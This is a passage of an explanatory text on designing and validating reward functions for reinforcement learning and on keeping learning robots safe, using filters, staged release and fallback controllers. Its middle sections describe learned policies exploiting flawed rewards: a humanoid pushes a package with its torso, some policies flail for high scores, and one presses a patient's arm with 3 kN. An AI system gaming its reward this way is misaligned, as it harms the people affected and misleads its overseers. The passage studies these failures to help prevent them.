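For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk teenage drivers by taking the rate for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the worst of any age group, and multiplying it by 37 to account for illegal levels of alcohol. All nine reward functions would score driving above staying parked even with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers.

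These figures are rough. The papers seldom gave everything needed to calculate a return, so Knox and colleagues assumed speeds and route lengths, often 1 km, and generally chose assumptions that favored the successful part of a drive. They expect other reasonable assumptions to change the numbers but not the overall result. One of the seven failures was a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by real-road standards. Without it, the count is six out of eight. The human figures cover only crashes reported to the police, so they leave out many minor collisions.

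Route length matters because the distance per crash is proportional to it. The two reward functions that passed the first test came from routes of 20 and 40 metres. If the crowd-driving task had the same returns on a 10 km route, the limit would rise from 1 km per crash to about 256 km. That is much better, but still several times worse than the roughly 2,000 km per crash that the comparison implies for the drunk teenager.

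Knox and colleagues also ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Including it would do little to fix the reward functions that give points for progress, because discounting shrinks the penalty for a crash late in the drive far more than the points for the first few metres.

The audit is now dated. It covers research prototypes, nearly all of them in simulators, so we can learn little from it about the cars that companies run today. No audit from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the calculation on newer driving rewards. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) came closest in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. They sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, but did not calculate returns. They found that most papers simply added the terms together, that several left out comfort, and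 that the simplest safety terms gave the same penalty for a slow scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. They recommended a penalty that grows with the severity of the collision, plus a continuous penalty for risky situations, such as a short time until impact.

Abouelazm and colleagues also looked for ways to validate a reward function and found only the eight checks. They considered these impractical to do by hand for something as complicated as city traffic, and called for an automatic version. Their criticism applies mainly to the search for loopholes. The crash test takes a few minutes, so a team has no good reason to skip it.

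Some checks for flawed reward functions can already be automated. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the reward function as a small machine that moves between states, such as "far from an obstacle" and "too close". A program called a model checker then searches a simplified model of the car and its surroundings for any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. One such rule is that no part of the reward may rise once the car is too close. If the program finds a violation, the designer can correct the reward before training begins, but the designer still has to think of the rule to check.

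### Scoring a reward function against people's rankings

The crash test compares two or three trajectories. With a larger set, a designer can measure how far a reward function agrees with somebody who knows the task. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. An expert ranks a set of trajectories, a program ranks the same set by return, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

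σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only by return, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete reversal. The formula is called Kendall's tau-b.

An example from the paper compares four items: a successful drive with a return of 10, a parked car with 0, a crash with −50, and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of the successful drive and a 10 percent chance of the crash. The gamble's average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above the parked car, whereas most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

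The one disagreement in this example is the fault the indifference check is designed to find, but the coefficient gives it no more weight than any other pair. A ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs, so a reward function that got only the gamble wrong would score 64/66, or 0.97. A designer should therefore look at which pairs disagree, especially where safety is concerned, and not rely on the coefficient alone.

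The coefficient has two practical advantages. It requires knowing only which trajectories are better, not the true reward function. Its score also stays the same when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, and Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, provided that runs go on indefinitely and the trajectories in each pair begin from the same distribution of starting states.

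The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on a version of Hungry Thirsty, the small game for which experts had often written faulty reward functions. Each participant saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. When shown only the reward functions, participants picked the one that trained better policies 65 percent of the time. Adding the coefficient raised this to 93 percent, and adding a plot of the two rankings as well raised it to 95 percent. The paper's headline gain of 41 percent is relative, and the absolute gain from the coefficient was 28 percentage points.

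Participants also found the choice less taxing with the coefficient. They took about half as long, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison leaves out the time an expert would spend ranking trajectories. Three of the 11 participants chose perfectly without help.

The test conditions favored the method. The "expert" was the task metric, which produced the ranking automatically and without mistakes. A real expert would be slower and less consistent. Participants also only had to choose between finished reward functions, which is much easier than writing one.

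In a second study, closer to real work, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. This time a person, one of the researchers, had watched pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each. All the participants could see the returns of the trajectories in 15 of these pairs, and six participants also saw the coefficient after every change to the weights.

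The final reward functions of those six produced landers that reached the pad in 63 percent of trials, against 20 percent for the other five. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). In the group without the coefficient, the standard error was also 20 percentage points. With five people, this means one must have succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never, so the group's average would have doubled if one more had succeeded as often. People with the coefficient made almost as many adjustments, averaging 44 each against 50. The researchers then had a program fit the weights directly to people's choices.

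Harder tasks may also need far more comparisons. On the small grid, scores from 12 trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested how well the coefficient predicted which reward function would train the preferred driver in a realistic racing game. The coefficient did comfortably better than guessing only after about 100 pairwise preferences. The project collected 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, so the coefficient probably contributed little to its results.

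### Choosing the next test

A reward function that scores well on a set of trajectories may still be flawed in situations missing from the set. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including varied behaviour, for instance by partly training several learners on different reward functions. This varies what the machine does, but the designer still has to decide which situations to test it in.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that proposes places to test a reward function. It builds on inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as only evidence about the true one. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot has tested it only on wide paths. There, the robot takes the same route whether the penalty for passing close to people is small or large, so these tests can't reveal which penalty the designer needs. A narrow path is a more useful test because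 the small penalty lets the robot squeeze past a pedestrian, while the large one makes it wait.

The method repeats four steps:

1. The designer writes a reward function that gives good behaviour in the environments tested so far.
2. The program updates a collection of possible true reward functions, favouring those under which the resulting behaviour would score well.
3. It draws a random batch of new environments and estimates how much the designer's answer in each would narrow the collection.
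4. It shows the designer the most informative environment, and the designer revises the reward function if the robot behaves badly there.

The estimate in the third step is the expected drop in uncertainty:

I(M) = H(w | tests so far) − E[H(w | tests so far, and the answer in M)]

Here M is the proposed environment, w is the unknown true reward function, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out the remaining possibilities are. If every plausible reward function leads to the same behaviour in M, the designer's answer rules nothing out, so I(M) is close to zero.

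He and Dragan tried this on a simplified driving task, in which a car merges into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. They compared their method with picking environments at random and with picking the most crowded ones. In tests with simulated designers, their method led to better driving in new environments than either alternative. The crowded roads were repetitive, and earlier revisions of the reward function had usually dealt with the problems they exposed. One environment that did reveal a flaw was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the car crashed.

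They then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who revised reward functions over four rounds with each method. He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as those against colliding, leaving the road or stopping. Reward functions designed with the proposed environments led to the fewest violations on average.

A simpler program could search for environments in which the car breaks the most rules, which He and Dragan note is common in industry, but it can miss clear failures. Some of the environments that experts rated as the clearest failures involved no violations. In several of these, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. An expert can tell from a near miss that the reward function needs work, even though the car hasn't broken a rule against collisions.

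The method takes a lot of computation, because the program has to plan the car's behaviour for every possible reward function in every candidate environment. With 500 reward functions and 100 environments, it must make 50,000 plans before it can propose one test. He and Dragan could do this because their simulated car followed known equations and a fast planner could handle many cases at once. Replacing each plan with a full run of reinforcement learning would be impractical, and they leave that problem open. The program is also not guaranteed to find the worst cases, and it can propose only environments that the simulator can produce. If the simulator has no icy roads, for example, the program can't show the designer how the car behaves on ice.

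## Do language models write better reward functions?

Most experts design reward functions by trial and error, and a language model can now do this work. It writes the reward function as a short program, receives a report on the policy trained with it, and revises the program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such systems under the same conditions, using a framework called Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD).

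### One round of the search

One of its examples is a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. The language model received a description of the task and the simulator's source code, but not the reference reward, the reward function that comes with the simulated task. It wrote eight reward functions, each with separate terms for things such as reaching and pressing. The system checked that all eight ran, then trained one policy on each for a million steps.

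The best policy pressed the button in 89 percent of trials and the worst in 0 percent, so a reward program can run without errors and still be useless. The system kept the best of the eight programs and recorded how the value of each term had changed during training. It gave those figures to the language model, which wrote a revised version, and the cycle repeated.

Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this method. Earlier programs that searched for reward functions either needed a great many training runs or could only adjust a form that people had fixed in advance. Eureka still needs a task metric to choose the best reward function in each round, and such a metric is much harder to define for considerate behaviour on a pavement than for pressing a button.

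Every candidate also requires a training run, so some systems screen reward functions first. CARD keeps trajectories from earlier rounds and rejects any reward function that doesn't score the successful ones above the failures. BIRD tried a similar check, which required a reward function to give an expert demonstration a higher reward than random movement. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, so it was too easy for the language model used.

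### Replacing the task metric

Winning a race with good sportsmanship has no obvious task metric. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* used a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to compare pairs of trained drivers in the racing game. One of the researchers then watched the winner and typed comments for the next round.

The researchers ran this search ten times, with four rounds in each. They took limits on collisions and time off the track from GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level driver. Experts had spent a long time refining GT Sophy's reward function. All ten final drivers stayed within those limits, and three also had a better average finishing position than GT Sophy.

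When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten drivers stayed within the limits. A simpler version kept the human comments but trained only one reward function per round, and eight of its ten drivers stayed within the limits. Ten searches are a small sample, but the human comments seem to have helped more with this than training several reward functions per round.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) replaced the task metric with more detailed visual feedback in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. Their system splits an instruction into subtasks. A vision-language model watches each trained policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score in words.

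In one case, a simulated humanoid had to push a package to a target. It soon succeeded every time, but it did so by leaning its torso on the package. The vision-language model reported weak hand contact, so the system multiplied the reward for forward movement by the contact of the hand that was pressing less. Over the following rounds, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Eureka scored 0.28 on this task, partly because its robot threw the package.

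Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent's average score for following instructions was 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the human-written rewards. Its success rate was 42 percent, slightly below Eureka's but above the 8 percent for the human-written rewards. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the two automated systems succeeded 90 and 87 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the human-written rewards.

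Another vision-language model scored the videos for how well they followed instructions, and no people rated them. This evaluation favors a system that revises its reward until its results pass a check by a vision-language model.

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) moved the work to physical robot arms, using coding agents, language models that write and run programs. The agents first write a program that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. People supply a few minutes of labelled recordings of both outcomes and assess the agents' work. To confirm that a zip tie is fastened, for instance, the program checks images from two cameras for the strap passing through the head, because a single view can be misleading.

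The researchers then freeze the check, so the agents can rewrite the training method but not the definition of success. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the task reward fixed. Any error in the check would also be frozen, so people still need to look at the finished work.

The agents reached 99 percent success on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting zip ties, but each trial allowed eight retries. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded 44 percent of the time would reach 99 percent within eight attempts. The real attempts were not independent, since the robot could respond to its last failure, and Xiao and colleagues count that recovery as part of the skill. All three agents they compared learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two failed on the real table.

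### Six systems under the same conditions

These projects used different language models, learning algorithms and tests, so their published scores are weak evidence of which method is best. BIRD reimplemented 14 published methods as settings of one program and compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks. One language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the reward functions for all six. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, while CARD trained four.

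REvolve, which keeps several groups of reward functions and combines the good ones, was the strongest method. It performed best on three of the four sets of tasks and came behind the Reward Design Agent on the fourth. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

Later rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. In a separate test of Eureka with 16 candidate reward functions, revising them over several rounds worked about as well as writing them all at once on seven of ten tasks, and better on three harder tasks.

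The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, CARD and the Reward Design Agent, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the moment in training when its return was highest, instead of the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking reward functions by task success
- letting the language model refer to its last four exchanges.

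The other 26 included some natural suggestions, such as adding tips on reward design to the instructions or supplying the simulator's source code. They also included feedback on each term of the reward, a central part of Eureka.

Breaking the task into subtasks in the instructions had no clear benefit either. Yet Lee and colleagues found that adding subtasks to their system raised its success rate at plugging in a charger from 83 to 100 percent, averaged over three seeds. A technique may help one system with one delicate task and do nothing elsewhere, and testing it on one or two tasks isn't enough to show whether the benefit is that narrow. An engineer who wants to use it on another robot should test it there first.

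With nine tasks, the test of the 26 choices could easily have missed a modest benefit. One of the four choices that looked clearly helpful could also be a fluke, because about one useless choice in 40 will look that way by chance at the confidence level used.

Some independent evidence suggests that keeping a history helps. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores every reward function it has tried, with notes on the resulting behaviour. On three tasks that required a particular gait, removing this record cut average accuracy from 51 to 11 percent.

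The BIRD researchers next tried 24 combinations of choices on four tasks and turned the best into two new methods. These ranked first and second across all 21 tasks, and kept those ranks when the researchers excluded every task used in development. One of the two methods never used the task metric during its search. These results are a good reason to test combinations directly instead of collecting refinements from separate papers. But all the tasks used simulated robots, and the researchers did not check whether the results hold with a different language model.

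### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies to find out whether higher scores meant better behaviour. They judged how fully each robot completed its task and, for most clips, whether it moved as they would expect. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlation measures how similarly the clips rank on the two.

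| Set of tasks | What the simulated robot does | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | An arm presses buttons and opens doors | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Simple bodies run, hop or swim | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | An arm feeds or washes a patient | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks or crawls | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

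The last two correlations are low for different reasons. In Assistax, the arm often reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the video did not show whether the tool was touching the right place. People rated these clips too generously, and the benchmark score may well be more accurate. In HumanoidBench, the score rewards upright, forward movement that the raters did not consider walking.

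Of 67 learned HumanoidBench policies, nine earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some made the humanoid flail its limbs. To rule out a quirk of the learning process, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. These earned comparable rewards, so the reference reward is at fault.

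An Assistax policy for scratching a patient's itch also earned at least 75 percent of the reference reward. At one point, it pressed the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The policy did badly on a separate Assistax score meant to reflect what patients prefer. That score could have been used to reject the policy, but the search ranked candidates by other measures.

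This was a small study. Both raters helped write the paper, and although they didn't know which method had produced a clip, they knew the purpose of the study. On the few clips that both rated, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for natural movement. The correlation for Assistax is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.76. The force on the patient's arm, however, was measured and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

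A minority of the successful clips showed strange behaviour. Of the 75 clips that the raters scored highly for completing the task, they gave 11 (15 percent) a low rating for natural movement.

### Can a model judge the video?

If people can't see from video how hard a tool is pressing, a vision-language model probably can't detect it either. In the Gran Turismo study, the model matched people's choices 74 percent of the time with both video and driving data, and 63 percent with video alone. People agreed with one another 79 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

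In BIRD, the vision-language model rated poor policies about as accurately as people did, but it was much less accurate on good ones. For policies with high benchmark scores, its ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. A search that relies on such ratings is therefore guided least accurately near the end, when it has to choose between good candidates.

Sadikoglu and colleagues report a more extreme case. A panel of three vision-language models gave one robot dog's trot an average of 3.94 out of 5, but the same policy scored 0 percent on a measure that combined staying upright, keeping to the right speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly. Measurements can be incomplete too. For two gaits of a simulated four-legged robot, people preferred the ROOT system's policies overall, even though other systems had produced more accurate foot contacts. Across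 the three gaits people judged, they preferred ROOT in 51 to 63 percent of comparisons, and the lower figure is close to chance.

Some of the errors have simple causes. A vision-language model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the BIRD researchers noticed only because people looked at the clips. They rendered those clips again, and they recommend giving the model any measurements the task depends on, such as speed. The Gran Turismo results support this recommendation.

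### When the search is worth running

Automated search saves expert time, and it can produce behaviour that nobody has written a reward for. In Gran Turismo, one search produced a driver that raced in reverse, and another produced one that drifted round corners. The rewards can also work outside a simulator. Sadikoglu and colleagues trained a trot in simulation and ran it on a physical robot dog, which kept the correct diagonal step pattern.

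The evidence that language models write better reward functions than human experts is weak, because most of the comparisons are uneven. The human-written reward is usually a single formula that came with the benchmark, while the automated system trains 20 or 40 policies and keeps the best. An expert with 40 attempts would probably improve the formula too. GT Sophy's carefully refined reward is a harder baseline, and most of the automated searches did not beat it.

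The search can also take a lot of time and equipment. Training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation consoles. Each automated search trained 20 policies for about a fifth as long, the equivalent of roughly 40 days on the same equipment, before the final training began. On physical robots, Xiao and colleagues cut the time to learn pin insertion from more than 90 minutes to about 40 by using eight robots instead of one, but the cost of running the language models grew much faster than the number of robots.

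A search that trains dozens of policies and keeps the highest scorer is also more likely to exploit a flaw in the task metric than a person who writes a single reward function. If the delivery company ranked reward functions only by parcels delivered on time, the search could favour one that makes the robot squeeze past pedestrians. The company should therefore apply its limit on close passes to every candidate. Before the winning policy runs on a real robot, someone should also watch a video of it with the speeds and contact forces displayed alongside.

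## How is a learning machine kept from doing damage?

A policy that scores well and looks sensible on video can still hit someone on its first day outdoors, because a simulator always leaves out something found on a real pavement. No single protection catches every failure, so teams use several. These are, in roughly the order a team meets them: practice in simulation, limits on the machine's actions, a safety filter, supervised trials, a staged release, monitoring and a fallback controller.

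### Practice in simulation

Training on the real machine from the start is slow and risky, so most teams begin in a simulator. In workshop slides, the engineering company Bosch (2024) describes the usual practice in three steps: build a simulator, randomise the conditions, and "hope for the best".

For the delivery robot, randomising might mean that each simulated run uses a different braking deceleration, between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s², and a different delay before the brakes take effect, between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds. A policy trained on only one value can come to depend on it exactly, so training on the whole range makes the policy leave a margin for variation. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021), who review several years of work on robots at Google in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also pushed their robots during training, either at random or in ways chosen to destabilise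 them.

Randomisation prevents failures caused by small differences between the simulator and the machine, but not those caused by effects the simulator lacks altogether. Ibarz and colleagues tested two leading algorithms of the time on simulated walking and grasping. Both learned efficiently when commands took effect at once but failed when the researchers lengthened the delay. The researchers fixed this by giving the policy a short record of its recent observations and actions, which lets it allow for commands that have not yet taken effect.

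Practitioners disagree about how much to randomise. Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin, in a webinar for the robot maker Humanoid, advises randomising less than most people expect. He would rather measure the real robot carefully and put the measurements into the simulator, a process called system identification. When laboratories struggle with reinforcement learning, he says, poor system identification is usually the reason. Ibarz and colleagues randomise more freely, though they too have seen very varied training lower a policy's performance. Each approach suits different quantities. An engineer can weigh the delivery robot and time its brakes, so there is little point in training for a robot of twice the weight. Training does need to cover a range of values for conditions the engineer can't measure in advance, such as how slippery wet leaves will be.

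Elle Miller warns in *The art of robot reinforcement learning* (2026) that many people start training without knowing their simulator's physics. With too few calculation steps, for example, solid objects pass through each other. She recommends spending a day reading the simulator's documentation, which can save months of debugging.

A simulator is also the cheapest place to test a policy before real-world use, provided that the test conditions differ from the training conditions. Ibarz and colleagues use separate conditions for training and evaluation, which differ in whatever the policy has to cope with. For example, if the robot must handle new objects, the test objects must not appear in training.

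### Limits on what the machine can do

Engineers can make some dangerous actions impossible. The program controlling Google's grasping arms generated movements at random and rejected any that would take the arm outside the space above its bin or exceed its geometric limits. Such checks cover only what the engineers have modelled, so a force sensor near the gripper stopped the arm when it hit something unexpected.

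On the delivery robot, a cap of 2 m/s in the motor controller and a map of permitted paths would do a similar job. However badly the policy was trained, the robot couldn't speed down a flight of steps. But a fixed limit doesn't adjust to the robot's surroundings, and a speed of 2 m/s that is fine on an empty path is far too fast beside a toddler.

Machines also need protection from their own learning. Learners explore by adding random noise to their actions, and noise that changes at every step makes a robot jerk, which can wreck gearboxes and motors. Raffin, in *Designing and Running Real-World Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a keynote of February 2024, lists four ways to avoid breaking a robot:

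- choosing the actions well, such as controlling the force on a tendon instead of the position of a motor
- hard constraints and safety layers
- prior knowledge about the task
- smoother exploration.

He and his colleagues address the last of these by making the noise depend on the robot's state, so that it changes gradually as the robot moves. Ibarz and colleagues agree about the problem and list other solutions, including penalties for jerky motion and filters that smooth the commands. They found that all work well, though some need extra tuning.

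Morgenstein protects the joints through the motor settings. A joint controller acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards a target, and he sets the stiffness so that even a command to cross the joint's whole range produces no more than the maximum torque. A joint with 2 radians of travel and a limit of 40 newton metres gets a stiffness of 40/2 = 20. He sets the damping to about a twentieth of the stiffness, which is 1 in this case. He admits that this is a rule of thumb. Soft joints are safer, but his main reason for using them is that they help a policy explore.

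### A filter that brakes

A safety filter checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that would break a safety limit. For the delivery robot, the filter needs to know how far the robot travels before it stops. At speed v, with braking deceleration a and a delay t before the brakes act, the stopping distance is

D = vt + v²/(2a)

At 2 m/s, with braking at 2 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the stopping distance is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 m. The engineers set the filter to brake whenever an obstacle is within 1.5 m, whatever the policy proposes, which leaves a margin of 0.3 m.

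If the filter checks the distance ten times a second, the robot can travel up to 20 of those 30 centimetres between checks. It may therefore start braking at 1.3 m and stop 10 centimetres from the obstacle, so a sensor that overestimates distances by more than that can cause a collision.

The calculation also assumes a dry path and a stationary obstacle. On wet leaves, where the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 2.2 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 1.2 m/s. A person walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s covers about 1.5 m in the 1.1 seconds the robot takes to stop, so they collide before it stops, again with the robot moving at about 1.2 m/s. However bad the policy is, the filter prevents the collisions its designers planned for, but not those where its model of the world is wrong or where the sensors don't detect an obstacle, such as a glass door.

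Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, distinguish filters by how they intervene. A switching filter hands control to a simple backup controller when the policy is about to take the system out of the safe region. Engineers can work out that region in advance, as with the 1.5 m rule, or a program can test each action before it is taken. To keep a simulated pendulum upright, the program predicted the result of the proposed action and then up to 100 further steps under the backup controller. If the pendulum tipped too far anywhere in that prediction, the backup controller took over immediately.

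The other kind of filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the machine safe. It commonly uses a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter lets h shrink only in proportion to what is left of it:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

For the delivery robot, let h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. If the obstacle stands still, h shrinks at the robot's speed v, so with α = 1 per second the rule becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. The robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when it is 2.5 m away and up to 1 m/s at 1.5 m, and it comes to rest about half a metre from the obstacle. If the policy proposes a speed below the limit, the filter does not change it.

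The constant α must be small enough for the robot's brakes. Following the rule takes a deceleration of αv. At 2 m/s and α = 1 this is 2 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver. With α = 2 the robot would need 4 m/s², so the guarantee would not hold in practice.

### What a policy learns behind a filter

A filter that runs during training keeps the learner from experiencing the results of its worst actions. If the delivery robot heads for a pedestrian and the filter stops it, the robot loses a second or two and carries on. The reward contains no signal that the robot should have slowed down by itself.

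Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies in simulation to find out how much this matters. In one task, a spacecraft had to dock under a speed limit that fell as it approached, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m. The researchers tested the trained policies with the filter on and off. The table shows the share of successful dockings for one algorithm, PPO, with a switching filter that predicts ahead.

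| Docking task | Penalty for each intervention in training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Three dimensions | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

In the first row, the policies had come to depend on the filter. Penalising them for triggering it reduced the dependence in two dimensions, and in three dimensions the penalised policies did just as well without the filter. No dependence appeared on the easy pendulum task. Dependence also varied between seeds, so a team that trains a single policy can't assume that the policy is free of it.

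Across all the experiments, training with no filter and a penalty for breaking the limits produced the most reliable policies, but this is an option only in a simulator. Where the learner must stay safe throughout, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a filter plus a penalty for each intervention. They also prefer a switching filter with a safe region calculated in advance. It intervenes at the last moment, so the learner gets more varied experience than with a filter that repeatedly steers it away from the region's boundary.

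*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a different result for a policy that also decides how long to wait before its next control update. Longer waits save communication. When the researchers switched off both the filter and its penalty, the average wait on a simulated quadrotor fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds, and a measure of how far the machine strayed from its position tripled. The filter seems to have helped the learner by keeping it in the useful part of the task, but the test can't separate the filter's effect from the penalty's because the researchers removed both at once. A team would do well to try both arrangements on its own machine.

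Another result from the same paper shows why a team has to log interventions. When the researchers fixed the waiting time and let the policy learn only the control commands, the filter intervened on 80.6 percent of steps in the pendulum task. The pendulum stayed up, but a conventional controller was doing most of the balancing.

The same can happen less visibly on the pavement. Suppose two policies each make 100 deliveries without touching anyone, but the filter intervenes 3 times with one and 300 times with the other. They score the same on the task metric. But if the filter fails once in 1,000 interventions, the first policy has a failure about every 33,000 deliveries and the second about every 333. For each intervention, the log should record the situation, the action the policy proposed and the action the robot carried out. Each entry is a possible near miss. Ibarz and colleagues also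 advise finding the root cause of every intervention a person has to make.

Some researchers have tried to make the learner itself safe, so that it needs no filter. Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate studies of these methods with the original code and found that the comparisons had given the new methods advantages, such as easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. This is a good reason to keep the filter separate from any component that learns.

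### Supervised trials, staged release and fallback

When the policy first runs on the real robot, a supervisor walks beside it with a stop button. The supervisor can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as the robot blocking a wheelchair ramp while it waits, but people react slowly. If the supervisor takes one second to react, the robot travels 2 m before the stop command goes out and another 1.2 m before it stops. The filter therefore has to handle anything that appears within 3.2 m.

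A staged release limits how many people a remaining flaw can affect. The company might start with ten robots in dry weather on quiet paths, then add rain, crowds and more robots if the robots' record is good enough. ENEOS began with similar caution, with operators approving each valve setting by hand for six months.

A small trial is too small to reliably reveal rare faults. If ten robots each make 20 trips a day and a dangerous fault appears once in 10,000 trips, the company will see it about once every 50 days. With 500 robots, it will appear about once a day. Each expansion of the fleet is therefore a new test, even if the software hasn't changed.

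Monitoring can detect slow changes. The delivery robot can record how far it rolls after every braking command. If that distance grows from 1.2 m to 1.4 m as the brakes wear, the 0.3 m margin has shrunk to 0.1 m, and a mechanic can fix the brakes before the filter fails. Monitoring can't prevent a sudden failure, and it detects trends only in what somebody thought to measure.

When a check fails, the machine needs something safe to do. Google's robots shut down if they were about to hit themselves or exceeded limits on torque, power or acceleration. These shutdowns happened occasionally even with policies that had passed every simulated test. Stopping is safe for an arm over a bin, but a walking robot falls over if it cuts its motors, so Ibarz and colleagues also trained a separate recovery policy to take over when a fall looked likely. This greatly reduced the number of falls. The delivery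 robot can stop on a pavement but shouldn't stop halfway across a road, so its fallback controller must be able to finish the crossing.

### A fighter aircraft with an old safety system

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. In late 2022, the Air Force and the military research agency DARPA let machine-learning software fly it as part of a programme called Air Combat Evolution. The programme led to a dogfight between the software and a human pilot in September 2023.

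The programme had begun with a simulated contest, in which eight finalists entered programs that ranged from handwritten rules to fully learned control. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one entry, in which a top-level policy chose between several policies trained for different parts of a fight. Public accounts of the later flights refer to machine learning in general, so it is less clear how much reinforcement learning was used to control the real aircraft.

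The aircraft's protection system is much older than its software. It was proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft nears a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot, since an aircraft can't just stop in flight. The system acts as both a switching filter and a fallback controller.

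The team upgraded the computers in 2022 but deliberately left this safety system unchanged. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the system made every flight "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. He also found its takeovers disconcerting, because for a moment the situation still seems to be getting worse. A supervisor who doesn't expect that might take the controls too early.

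DARPA (2023) reported that the first flights tested many situations per sortie, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. It reported no major problems, but the aircraft behaved differently from the simulation in some respects, which the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, saw as a reason for flight tests. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) attributed much of the progress to being able to change the software quickly and safely within a test period. Because the safety system was separate, the team could replace the learned part without proving the whole aircraft safe again.

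DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it doesn't count automatic takeovers, which need no pilot. The tests were also too narrow to support Gray's claim that every lesson applied to "every task you could give to an autonomous system". *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors, face uncooperative opponents or fly any missions beyond air combat. Two later programmes were to address some of these gaps: AIR, with several aircraft and incomplete information, and VENOM, with F-16s in their normal operational configuration.

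### Google's robot arms, day and night

Google's grasping project, from about 2018, is one of the best-documented cases of robots learning on real hardware at scale. The arms had to pick up unfamiliar objects using camera images. A random policy almost never succeeds at this, so the team first collected 200,000 attempts with a handwritten program that succeeded 15 to 30 percent of the time. They switched data collection to the learned policy only after its success rate had passed about 20 percent. After training on more than 1,000 kinds of object, the learned policy succeeded in 96 percent of grasps.

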